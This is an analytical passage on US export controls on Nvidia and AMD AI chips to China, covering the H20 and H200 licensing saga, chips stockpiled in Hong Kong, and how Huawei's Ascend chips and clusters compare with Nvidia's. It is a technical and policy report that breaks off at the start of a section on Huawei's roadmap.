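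BIS no longer used the speed of links between chips to decide which chips to restrict, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Neither rule had limited memory speed, so Nvidia could also give the H20 memory about a fifth faster than the H100's. As a result, the H20 has far more memory speed than its arithmetic units can use in most kinds of work.

By rough arithmetic, the H20 outperforms the H100 when serving few chatbot users at once. For each new word or part of a word that a chatbot writes, the chip reads the model's weights once and does about two operations with each weight for every user it is serving. If each weight takes up one byte, serving ten users means 20 operations per byte. The H20 can do 74 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read a byte, so with up to 37 users its memory limits its speed, and it is about a fifth faster than the H100.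 The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users. Because the H100 can do about 590 operations per byte, its arithmetic becomes the limit only at around 295 users. From there on, it is more than six times as fast as the H20.

In practice, chips also have to read back each user's conversation. This takes memory bandwidth, which favors the H20. No chip runs at its peak speed for long, either. Still, the H20 was clearly a good chip for running models and a poor one for training them.

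### The April 2025 licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors that this notice to the company covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20’s memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". A chip with little computing power could now need a licence because of its fast memory, which had not triggered the requirement before, or its fast interconnect, which BIS had stopped testing in 2023.

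The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. One group had argued that this was already happening. In a statement that Reuters reported, the group wrote that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls" on supercomputers (Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

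Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion on H20s it had in stock and supplies it had agreed to buy. Its sales to China nearly stopped. That July, Washington said it would allow them again, but Nvidia shipped few chips afterward.

The new requirement also affected AMD, on a smaller scale. It covered the MI308X, a version of the MI300X that AMD had slowed down for China (Fortune, 2025). AMD took a charge of about $800 million and estimated the full-year effect at $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. You et al. were unsure whether AMD had shipped the MI308X in large numbers before April.

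### What almost $18 billion bought

Nvidia sold about $17.9 billion of H20s in all, which comes to:

- about 1.09 million H20s for $13.3 billion in the year to January 2025, or 163,000 H100e
- about 400,000 H20s for $4.6 billion in the following quarter, or 60,000 H100e

The total is about 1.5 million chips and 220,000 H100e.

H100s and H200s cost other customers about $28,200 each in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025, according to estimates by You and colleagues. At those prices, $17.9 billion would have bought about 650,000 H100e, nearly three times what it actually bought. The difference, 430,000 H100e, equals about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If Chinese customers had spent the last $4.6 billion on Blackwells instead, at about $37,000 each, the total would have been nearly 800,000 H100e. These calculations assume that Nvidia could have supplied the extra chips at the usual price.

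The H20s were, however, a bargain for their memory bandwidth, which the H100e figures don't reflect. Together they have as much bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, while the same money would have bought only 650,000 H100s. For a company that mainly wanted to run chatbots, the H20 may have been worth its price even if the company had been free to buy any chip. This also helps explain why Washington turned its attention to memory in 2025.

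For training, though, the 2023 rule hurt Chinese companies a great deal. They spent at most about $7.4 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in the year to January 2024, or 19% of the $38.9 billion Nvidia took in from AI chips and servers, since sales of the A800 and H800 ended well before the year did. The following year they spent $13.3 billion and received 163,000 H100e, less than they had bought in 2022 and 2023 together.

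### Why the share fell while China kept buying

Chinese companies added far more compute in 2025 than in 2024, because Huawei's growing output more than made up for the lost H20s. Their share of the world's stock fell anyway:

| H100e | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added worldwide | about 4.9 million | about 13 million |
| American chips sold openly to China | 163,000 | at most 93,000 |
| Huawei chips | 180,000 | 530,000 |
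| Added by Chinese companies | about 340,000 | about 620,000 |
| Chinese share of what the world added | about 7% | just under 5% |
| Chinese share of the stock at year's end | 7% to 8% | 5% to 6% |

The world figure for 2024 assumes that the stock grew about 3.3-fold that year, its average annual rate since 2022, so the 7% in that column is less certain than the rest.

Chinese companies added about 80% more computing power in 2025 than in 2024, while the world as a whole added about 170% more. Most of the worldwide increase came from Nvidia, which Epoch AI estimates shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. China's official purchases from Nvidia fell by almost two-thirds over the same period, so China's share of the computing power Nvidia shipped dropped from about 5% to well under 1%.

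The April 2025 licence requirement explains only about half of that year's fall in China's share of the world's stock. If the US had not restricted the H20 and Chinese customers had kept spending $4.6 billion a quarter, they would have bought about 1.6 million H20s in 2025. That would have added 180,000 H100e to what they actually acquired and given them about 6.5% of the world's stock at the end of the year, still down from over 7% a year earlier. The 6.5% estimate may be too high, because some customers were probably stocking up in the spring for fear of a ban.

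The other half comes from the growing gap between the H20 and the chips everyone else could buy. The gap grows because the 2023 limits are fixed while Nvidia's best chips keep getting faster. An H20 has about a seventh the arithmetic speed of an H100 but only a fifteenth that of a B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000.

Newer chips also deliver more computing power for the money. In 2024 a Chinese company paid about $82,000 for enough H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, which cost an American company about $28,000. By 2025 the same speed cost about $76,000 in H20s but only about $15,000 in Blackwells, so Chinese customers went from paying about three times as much as their competitors to about five times.

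So China's share of computing power would have fallen even if it had kept up its spending. In 2024, Chinese customers accounted for 13% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue and got about 5% of the computing power it sold. With everyone else buying Blackwells, the same share of revenue would buy less than 3%.

Chinese companies would have had to buy about 2.8 million H20s in 2025 to keep their share of the world's stock at its end-of-2024 level. That would have cost about $32 billion, more than twice what they spent on H20s in 2024.

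## Why did few Nvidia chips reach China after Washington allowed sales again?

In July 2025, three months after blocking the H20, the US government told Nvidia it would license the chip again. In December it also agreed to license the H200, which does more than six times as much arithmetic. Chinese companies received few of either, mainly because their government discouraged them from buying H20s and then withheld permission to import most of the H200s. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China.

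Beijing's resistance began with the H20. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden ways for outsiders to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied there were any. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, or roughly 4,000 chips, compared with about 400,000 in the last full quarter before the American block. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, published that December, attributes the end of H20 sales to a Chinese ban.

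### What Washington offered

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US government would take 25%.

The H200 was the best offer Chinese customers had received since 2023. Nvidia planned to charge them about $27,000 per chip, ServerNews reported, citing Reuters. An H200 counts as one H100e, and in 2025 Chinese companies had paid about $76,000 for enough H20s to match that speed. Nvidia's other customers had been paying about $25,600 per H100 or H200. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock.

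The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials judge each application on its merits rather than presuming refusal. The easier review covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives two examples, Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which is just under the limit at about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is far over it at about 36,000.

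The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- It may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and six other countries.

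The 50% cap probably allowed sales of several hundred thousand H200s. Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by late 2025, though that figure includes H100s and chips for customers outside the United States.

Trump also imposed a 25% duty on imports of these chips into the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). The duty collects money on sales to China because the easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to America for testing before it sends them to China, and it owes the duty when they enter the United States. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

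### Many licences, few deliveries

Nvidia hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But the US Commerce Department only began issuing licences in the spring, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. By May, the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any.

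The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the department's licensing data in November. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the department had approved 272,000 chips for four companies as of May. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, which leaves 47,000 for Baidu and the carmaker BYD together. In all, Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips and received approval for nearly 880,000.

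Some of those requests probably exceeded what the customers meant to buy. Alibaba requested about 950,000 chips, which would have cost almost $26 billion at the H200's price. By comparison, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in all of 2026. Companies that expect officials to cut their requests have reason to ask for more than they need.

Even the approved chips were slow to arrive. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He called the quantity sent to mainland China and Hong Kong "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

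ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, after Chinese officials began to grant import licences case by case. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in storage in Hong Kong (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Both numbers come from unnamed people Reuters interviewed.

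The two governments' rules left few alternatives to keeping 600,000 AI chips in Hong Kong. It is an odd place for so many, since at 700 watts each they would draw 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) points out that the American rule counts Hong Kong as part of China. Nvidia could therefore use its China licences to ship there. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as a separate territory, so the chips could wait there without entering the mainland. A Chinese company that wanted to install its H200s in Malaysia instead would have needed a different licence, which American officials would presumably have refused. They would presumably also have refused to let one Chinese company transfer the chips to another.

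On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. It had also left them out of its sales forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, gave no reason. Nvidia also did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Political pressure at home may be one reason. Nvidia formed a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to handle the issue "very carefully". A simpler reason is that Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to Hong Kong while Beijing kept the last 600,000 there.

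Huang was back in charge by 1 December, when he told lawmakers that American companies should be free to compete in China within national security limits (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Nvidia had announced no new shipments by then. The January rule is still in force, but two senators have demanded a review of Nvidia's China licences, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes a bill that would let Congress block such licences.

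### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Chinese officials had two main worries about the H200, and the first was dependence on the United States. Three times since 2022, Washington had blocked the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies were buying. A company that built its data centres around the H200 could expect this to happen again.

They also worried about China's own chip industry. Chinese designers had nothing as good as the H200, so the largest customers would probably have chosen Nvidia, leaving Huawei and its rivals with less money and less experience of their customers' needs. Some American officials hoped for this, and seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's push for independence in chips (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). By January the White House adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia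 H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

Beijing mostly acted through private instructions to companies. In December 2025 officials from the state planning agency and the industry ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they needed and what for. The officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought a set proportion of Chinese chips. Beijing could enforce its instructions by refusing import approval to companies that ignored them. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing in August 2026 that the Chinese government had "restricted" sales of some H200 products.

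By July 2026 Chinese officials had decided to limit H200 imports rather than ban them. They told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could apply to import limited numbers of the chips for training models, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips. CNA attributes these details to The Information.

Splitting the work this way makes sense if the goal is to protect Chinese chipmakers without holding back Chinese AI developers too much. Developers need the H200 most for training, because of its fast arithmetic and Nvidia's mature software. Inference can run on weaker chips, and it gives Chinese chip designers a large and growing market.

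The companies themselves clearly wanted more H200s than they were getting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge licensed customers about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. A complete server includes other parts, but they can't account for most of the difference.

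Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is about twice what Chinese customers spent on H20s in total. A card that needs no American licence must have a TPP below 4,800, less than a third of an H100's, so 3 million of them would provide at most about 900,000 H100e. These are only orders, and Beijing could restrict the cards too.

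### Do 600,000 chips fit with $2.4 billion?

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That would pay for about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost $16.2 billion at that price, nearly seven times the reported sales.

Sales in the previous quarter narrow the gap only slightly. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Eastland and Ford reported. Even 1% of the October quarter's higher total of $107.6 billion would be less than $1.1 billion, or about 40,000 chips. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers at most about 130,000 H200s over the two quarters.

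Cheaper chips wouldn't explain the gap either. Financial Express (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, so it could include chips cheaper than the H200. But even if every chip had been an H20 at about $12,200, the money would have bought only about 200,000.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had shipped most of the chips in Hong Kong but not yet sold them. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, and a Chinese customer had little reason to accept an H200 that it couldn't import. The revenue fits the reported deliveries much better. If five internet companies had received 10,000 chips each, they would have paid about $1.35 billion. The remaining revenue, about $1 billion, would have come from smaller customers and from chips that buyers had paid for but not yet imported.

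The 600,000 figure may also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people. Still, Nvidia could have shipped that many. Of the 700,000 chips it had in stock in December 2025, 100,000 were a version that combines the H200 with an ordinary processor, leaving about 600,000 standard H200s. If Kessler was right that hardly any had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, Nvidia would have had to send about 150,000 a month from then until November to reach 600,000.

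The figures now look like this:

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export | 3.4 million |
| US government approved, to May 2026 | almost 880,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 H200s |
| Beijing might allow in, as of July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Nvidia sold, to 25 October 2026 | about 90,000 to 130,000 H200s |

American licensing explains most of the delay until spring, because the process took more than half a year and the Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD requested. After that, Beijing's limit mattered more, because Chinese companies had American permission for far more chips than their own government would let in.

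### What the chips in Hong Kong would add

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal 600,000 H100e. That is more than half of the roughly 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and about as much as they added during that year. The chips would add about 21% to ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of 2.8 million H100e, which includes smuggled and rented chips.

Their effect on China's share of the world's compute would be much smaller. If the world's stock reaches about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, another 600,000 would raise China's share by a little over one percentage point. That would roughly offset the fall in China's share since the end of 2025, but only temporarily, because the world would add that much compute in about a week at the pace implied for 2026.

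The H200s would count for more by memory bandwidth. Each can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so 600,000 of them have as much bandwidth as about 860,000 H100s. China's stock at the end of 2025 had the bandwidth of about 2.9 million H100s.

If Nvidia still owns the chips in Hong Kong, a count based on recorded sales, like Epoch AI's, would exclude them from China's total and add only the 90,000 to 130,000 chips that Nvidia has sold. Even those chips provide at least as much compute as Chinese companies openly bought from American chip designers in 2025.

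### A forecast that H200s would dominate

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast that legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of the compute that China acquired in 2026, and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25%. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends made illegally, through proxies, at factories outside China. He did not include rented chips.

His total was about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 800,000 H100e, since the B300, a later Blackwell chip, equals roughly 2.5 H100e. H200s would make up about 480,000 H100e of the total.

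By late October, Chinese companies had bought only about a fifth to a quarter of that number. If Grunewald was right about everything else, H200s would provide between 22% and 29% of China's new compute for the year, instead of 60%. The true share is probably smaller still, because his forecast for Huawei, about 200,000 H100e, looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 530,000 in 2025. If Huawei only matched those sales, H200s would provide at most about 20%, even before counting smuggled chips.

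Grunewald's forecast of 480,000 H200s was a reasonable guess at what Washington would allow and Nvidia could ship. The Commerce Department had approved more than that by May, and Nvidia seems to have sent more than that to Hong Kong. If Beijing had let them in, Chinese companies would have ended the year with about 700,000 H200s.

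## How do Chinese AI chips compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's best AI chip at the end of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, though its memory is slightly faster. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, does arithmetic about 17 times as fast as the 950DT and has memory more than five times as fast. Huawei tries to compensate by linking far more chips together than Nvidia does.

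The Ascend chip specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, except for the 910C's 16-bit speed, which comes from Blablová and Rahman. Speeds are theoretical peaks in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Approximate price |
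|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.75 (16-bit) | 128 | 3.2 | $26,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 144 | 4.0 | $20,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 (8-bit) | 80 | 3.35 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 (8-bit) | 141 | 4.8 | $27,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 (8-bit), 13.5 (4-bit) | 288 | 8.0 | $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17 (8-bit), 35 (4-bit) | 288 | 22 | – |

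The Ascend prices are rough estimates. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for the 950DT because there is no authoritative figure, and the 910C's price comes from Blablová and Rahman's estimate of how much arithmetic the chip provides per dollar. At these prices, a B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

### Why the 950DT has half the arithmetic but similar memory

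Memory bandwidth depends mainly on the memory stacks, not the logic dies, so Huawei can match the H100's bandwidth by fitting the 950DT with four stacks of fast enough memory.

The two logic dies in Huawei's 950DT cover about 800 square millimetres, almost the same area as the single die in Nvidia's H100, but they do about half as much arithmetic per square millimetre. The US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000 and a performance density of about 10, compared with 15,800 and 19 for the H100.

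Design choices explain some of the difference. Huawei used part of the 950's silicon for circuits that don't raise its peak speed but make the chip easier to program and better at irregular calculations. Clock speed and power limits matter too.

By Epoch's measure, the 950DT is also slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces, at about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.76. The main reason is that Huawei shrank the logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei expects to rely much more on China's SMIC for the 950. Large dies are expensive to make on a less mature process because they are more likely to contain a defect.

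Epoch AI uses a phone chip of 137 square millimetres to show how the share of working dies falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those phone chips work, then at the same density of defects only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's dies and about 35% of the 950's would work.

Nvidia's newer chips have a larger advantage because they have more silicon and denser transistors. A Blackwell chip's logic dies have about twice the total area of the 950's. Rubin also uses a TSMC process that fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production. Twice the area and twice the density alone would make Rubin about four times as fast as the 950DT. The remaining factor of about four must come from better arithmetic units, higher clock speeds, more power and other design improvements,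 such as moving the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate dies to leave more room for arithmetic.

Limited access to manufacturing can hold back even a well-designed Chinese chip. In 2022, the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100, which had a slightly higher 16-bit speed than Nvidia's H100 (1,024 trillion operations per second against 989 trillion). Blablová and Rahman note that export restrictions on TSMC's manufacturing kept the BR100 off the market.

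### Is the 950DT comparable to an H200?

Some analysts rank Huawei's 950 series with Nvidia's H200. That is reasonable for the 950DT's memory, which has a capacity of 144 gigabytes, compared with the H200's 141, and about five-sixths of the H200's bandwidth. But Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version, and Epoch AI assumes that the first 950DTs use this version because Chinese memory makers are more likely to be able to make eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

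For a model with 8-bit weights, the H200 should be faster however many users each chip serves. It is 20% faster with few users, when memory bandwidth limits speed, and about twice as fast with several hundred, when the limit is how quickly the chip can do arithmetic.

The 950DT looks much better against the H200 when models use 4-bit weights. It can calculate directly in 4-bit numbers at 2 PFLOPS, whereas the H200 has to convert them to a longer format, which limits it to about the same speed. On paper, the H200's advantage is then at most 20%. So the two chips are roughly comparable for running compressed models, but the 950DT is half as fast as the H200 for training in 8-bit numbers.

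### The 950PR's cheaper memory

A chatbot produces an answer in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the H20's fast memory helps with this stage.

Huawei makes a separate chip for each stage, with the same logic dies but different memory. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, introduced them in his 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The 950PR is for prefill and for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products. The 950DT is for decode and training.

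The 950PR's memory runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C's. Xu called it a low-cost form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the kind of memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. China could make much more LPDDR than HBM in early 2026, so this choice let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

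The 950PR's slower memory has little effect on prefill speed. In decode with few users, though, a 950PR would generate text at 40% of the 950DT's speed. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a graphics card without HBM, has about the same 4-bit computing speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR.

### Measured performance

Few independent measurements of Ascend chips exist. In the best-known one, DeepSeek put the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, but that figure is ambiguous. Blablová and Rahman interpret it as 593 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 60% of the H100's theoretical peak and would be an impressive 80% of the 910C's own.

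But H100s don't reach their peak speed either. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured them at 700 to 750 trillion operations per second. If DeepSeek compared the two chips in actual use, which seems more likely, the 910C ran at 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of its peak.

A few papers report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic throughput used for the calculations a model requires. *TurboGR* (2026) reports 25% and 39% on 910Bs when training two of its larger recommendation models, and less than 1% for a tiny one that couldn't keep the chips busy. These results may not apply to leading language models, which are far larger.

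MFU also depends on the peak speed that researchers assume. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses about 353 trillion operations per second, apparently for one of the two dies in a 910C. Half of the 910C's rated speed is 376 trillion, and using that figure instead would lower a reported MFU of 40% to about 38%.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910C chips, can do about 290 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 180 for an Nvidia NVL72 rack of B300s. Huawei's system also has about twice the memory bandwidth.

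Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and much more electricity. At about 700 watts per Huawei 910C and 1,200 per Nvidia B300, the chips alone draw about 270 kilowatts in Huawei's system and 86 in Nvidia's. Huawei's system draws about three times as much power but also performs more operations per second, so it uses nearly twice as much energy for each operation.

The network in Nvidia's NVL72 rack is better for jobs that fit on 72 chips, while the one in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has an advantage when a job needs a few hundred. Each chip in an NVL72 can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others in the rack, but only 0.1 to chips outside it. Each chip in a CloudMatrix 384 can send 0.4 terabytes per second to any of the other 383.

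Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 of its 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack, which has 72 chips. Huawei's system would use about 114 times as many chips, so by Huawei's own comparison, one Rubin chip has the computing power of about 17 of the 950DT.

Xu also projected that the larger system would use 21 times as many chips as the 384-chip system and have 17 times its training performance, so each 950DT would contribute about 20% less to training than a 910C does. The 950DT's smaller dies probably explain much of the difference, and the larger system may also lose some time to communication between chips.

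At this size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips an equally good connection. Epoch AI describes a network with three levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second for each chip, with 1 in each direction. But this is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and messages to distant chips may be delayed at crowded links.

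How much this matters depends on the workload. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) but use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store, which helps when the chips are weak. But the software has to keep most data traffic between neighbouring chips, or the chips will spend much of their time waiting for data.

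Distance also causes problems with power and reliability. Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so Huawei uses optical links, which Xu acknowledged have been less reliable. He said Huawei had made them 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting faults and switching to another path within about 100 billionths of a second.

A later design shows that the links use considerable power. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) announced a system of 4,096 chips that would ordinarily need 48,000 optical modules, or about 12 per chip. Using 5,500 units of a new type instead saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

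Huawei argues that large systems are worth these costs because communication takes up more than 40% of training time on clusters of ordinary servers. In its simulation of 100,000 chips, groups of about 4,000 achieved 2.75 times the MFU of eight-chip servers. But if communication took 40% of the time, removing it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Either communication took much more than 40% of the time on the simulated servers, or the larger groups gained in some other way.

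By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 384-chip systems. It has been less clear about the newer Atlas 950. On 17 September it announced that the system was in "large-scale commercial use", but Xu told reporters at the same conference that the 950DT systems were still in testing, with large-scale supply due around the end of the year. The system Huawei showed publicly in July had 1,024 accelerator cards, Tom's Hardware reported, an eighth of the maximum. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November.

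### CANN, CUDA and the difficulty of training

Developers need software to turn a model's calculations into instructions for the chips. Nvidia released its software, CUDA, in 2007, and Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, more than a decade later. CANN includes ready-made routines for common calculations, a compiler and a library that manages communication between chips.

Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. SemiAnalysis found that the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another, while serving each user at the same speed in both cases.

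Nvidia benefits because most AI researchers learned to program on its chips and most tools work on them first. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that developers often complain that Huawei's CANN software crashes and has poor documentation, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their code. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, now works on Huawei's Ascend chips through a plug-in. But *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the plug-in replaces large parts of the original code and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

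Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI. It then went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips.

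Several Chinese developers have since trained large models on Chinese chips:

- In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and usually takes much less compute than the initial pretraining.
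- Meituan, a food delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from over 35 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that Meituan did not name the chips' maker.
- China Telecom pretrained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*. The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, as *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) explains, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

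LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can now handle large training runs. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But a finished model doesn't show how efficiently the chips worked, since a developer can make up for poor utilisation with more chips or more time. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had done well in inference but were still struggling with training.

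Huawei believes the software gap is closing. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip design arm, said that CUDA matters much less to leading laboratories than it did two years ago, because they now write more of their own low-level code, often in newer programming languages. The 950 series also supports a programming style similar to CUDA's. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying this, but its argument about low-level code is plausible. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, so they have good reason to do the hard work of adapting their code to Ascends. According to Epoch AI, they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

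### Other Chinese chips

Huawei's Chinese rivals mostly sell chips that resemble Nvidia's older or weakened models. T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, makes an accelerator with 96 gigabytes of memory, which Chinese state television compared with Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Cambricon, an independent designer, sells the Siyuan 590, which is roughly comparable to Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

Kunlunxin is Baidu's chip company. Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 Kunlunxin P800 chips in 2025, and planned to follow the P800 with the M100 for inference in 2026 and the M300 for training and inference in 2027. Hygon makes ordinary processors based on technology it licensed from AMD, as well as AI accelerators. Its accelerators use software similar to AMD's, which makes it easier to move code from GPUs.

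### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of its two 960 chips and raised the planned 4-bit speeds of the 960PR and the 970:

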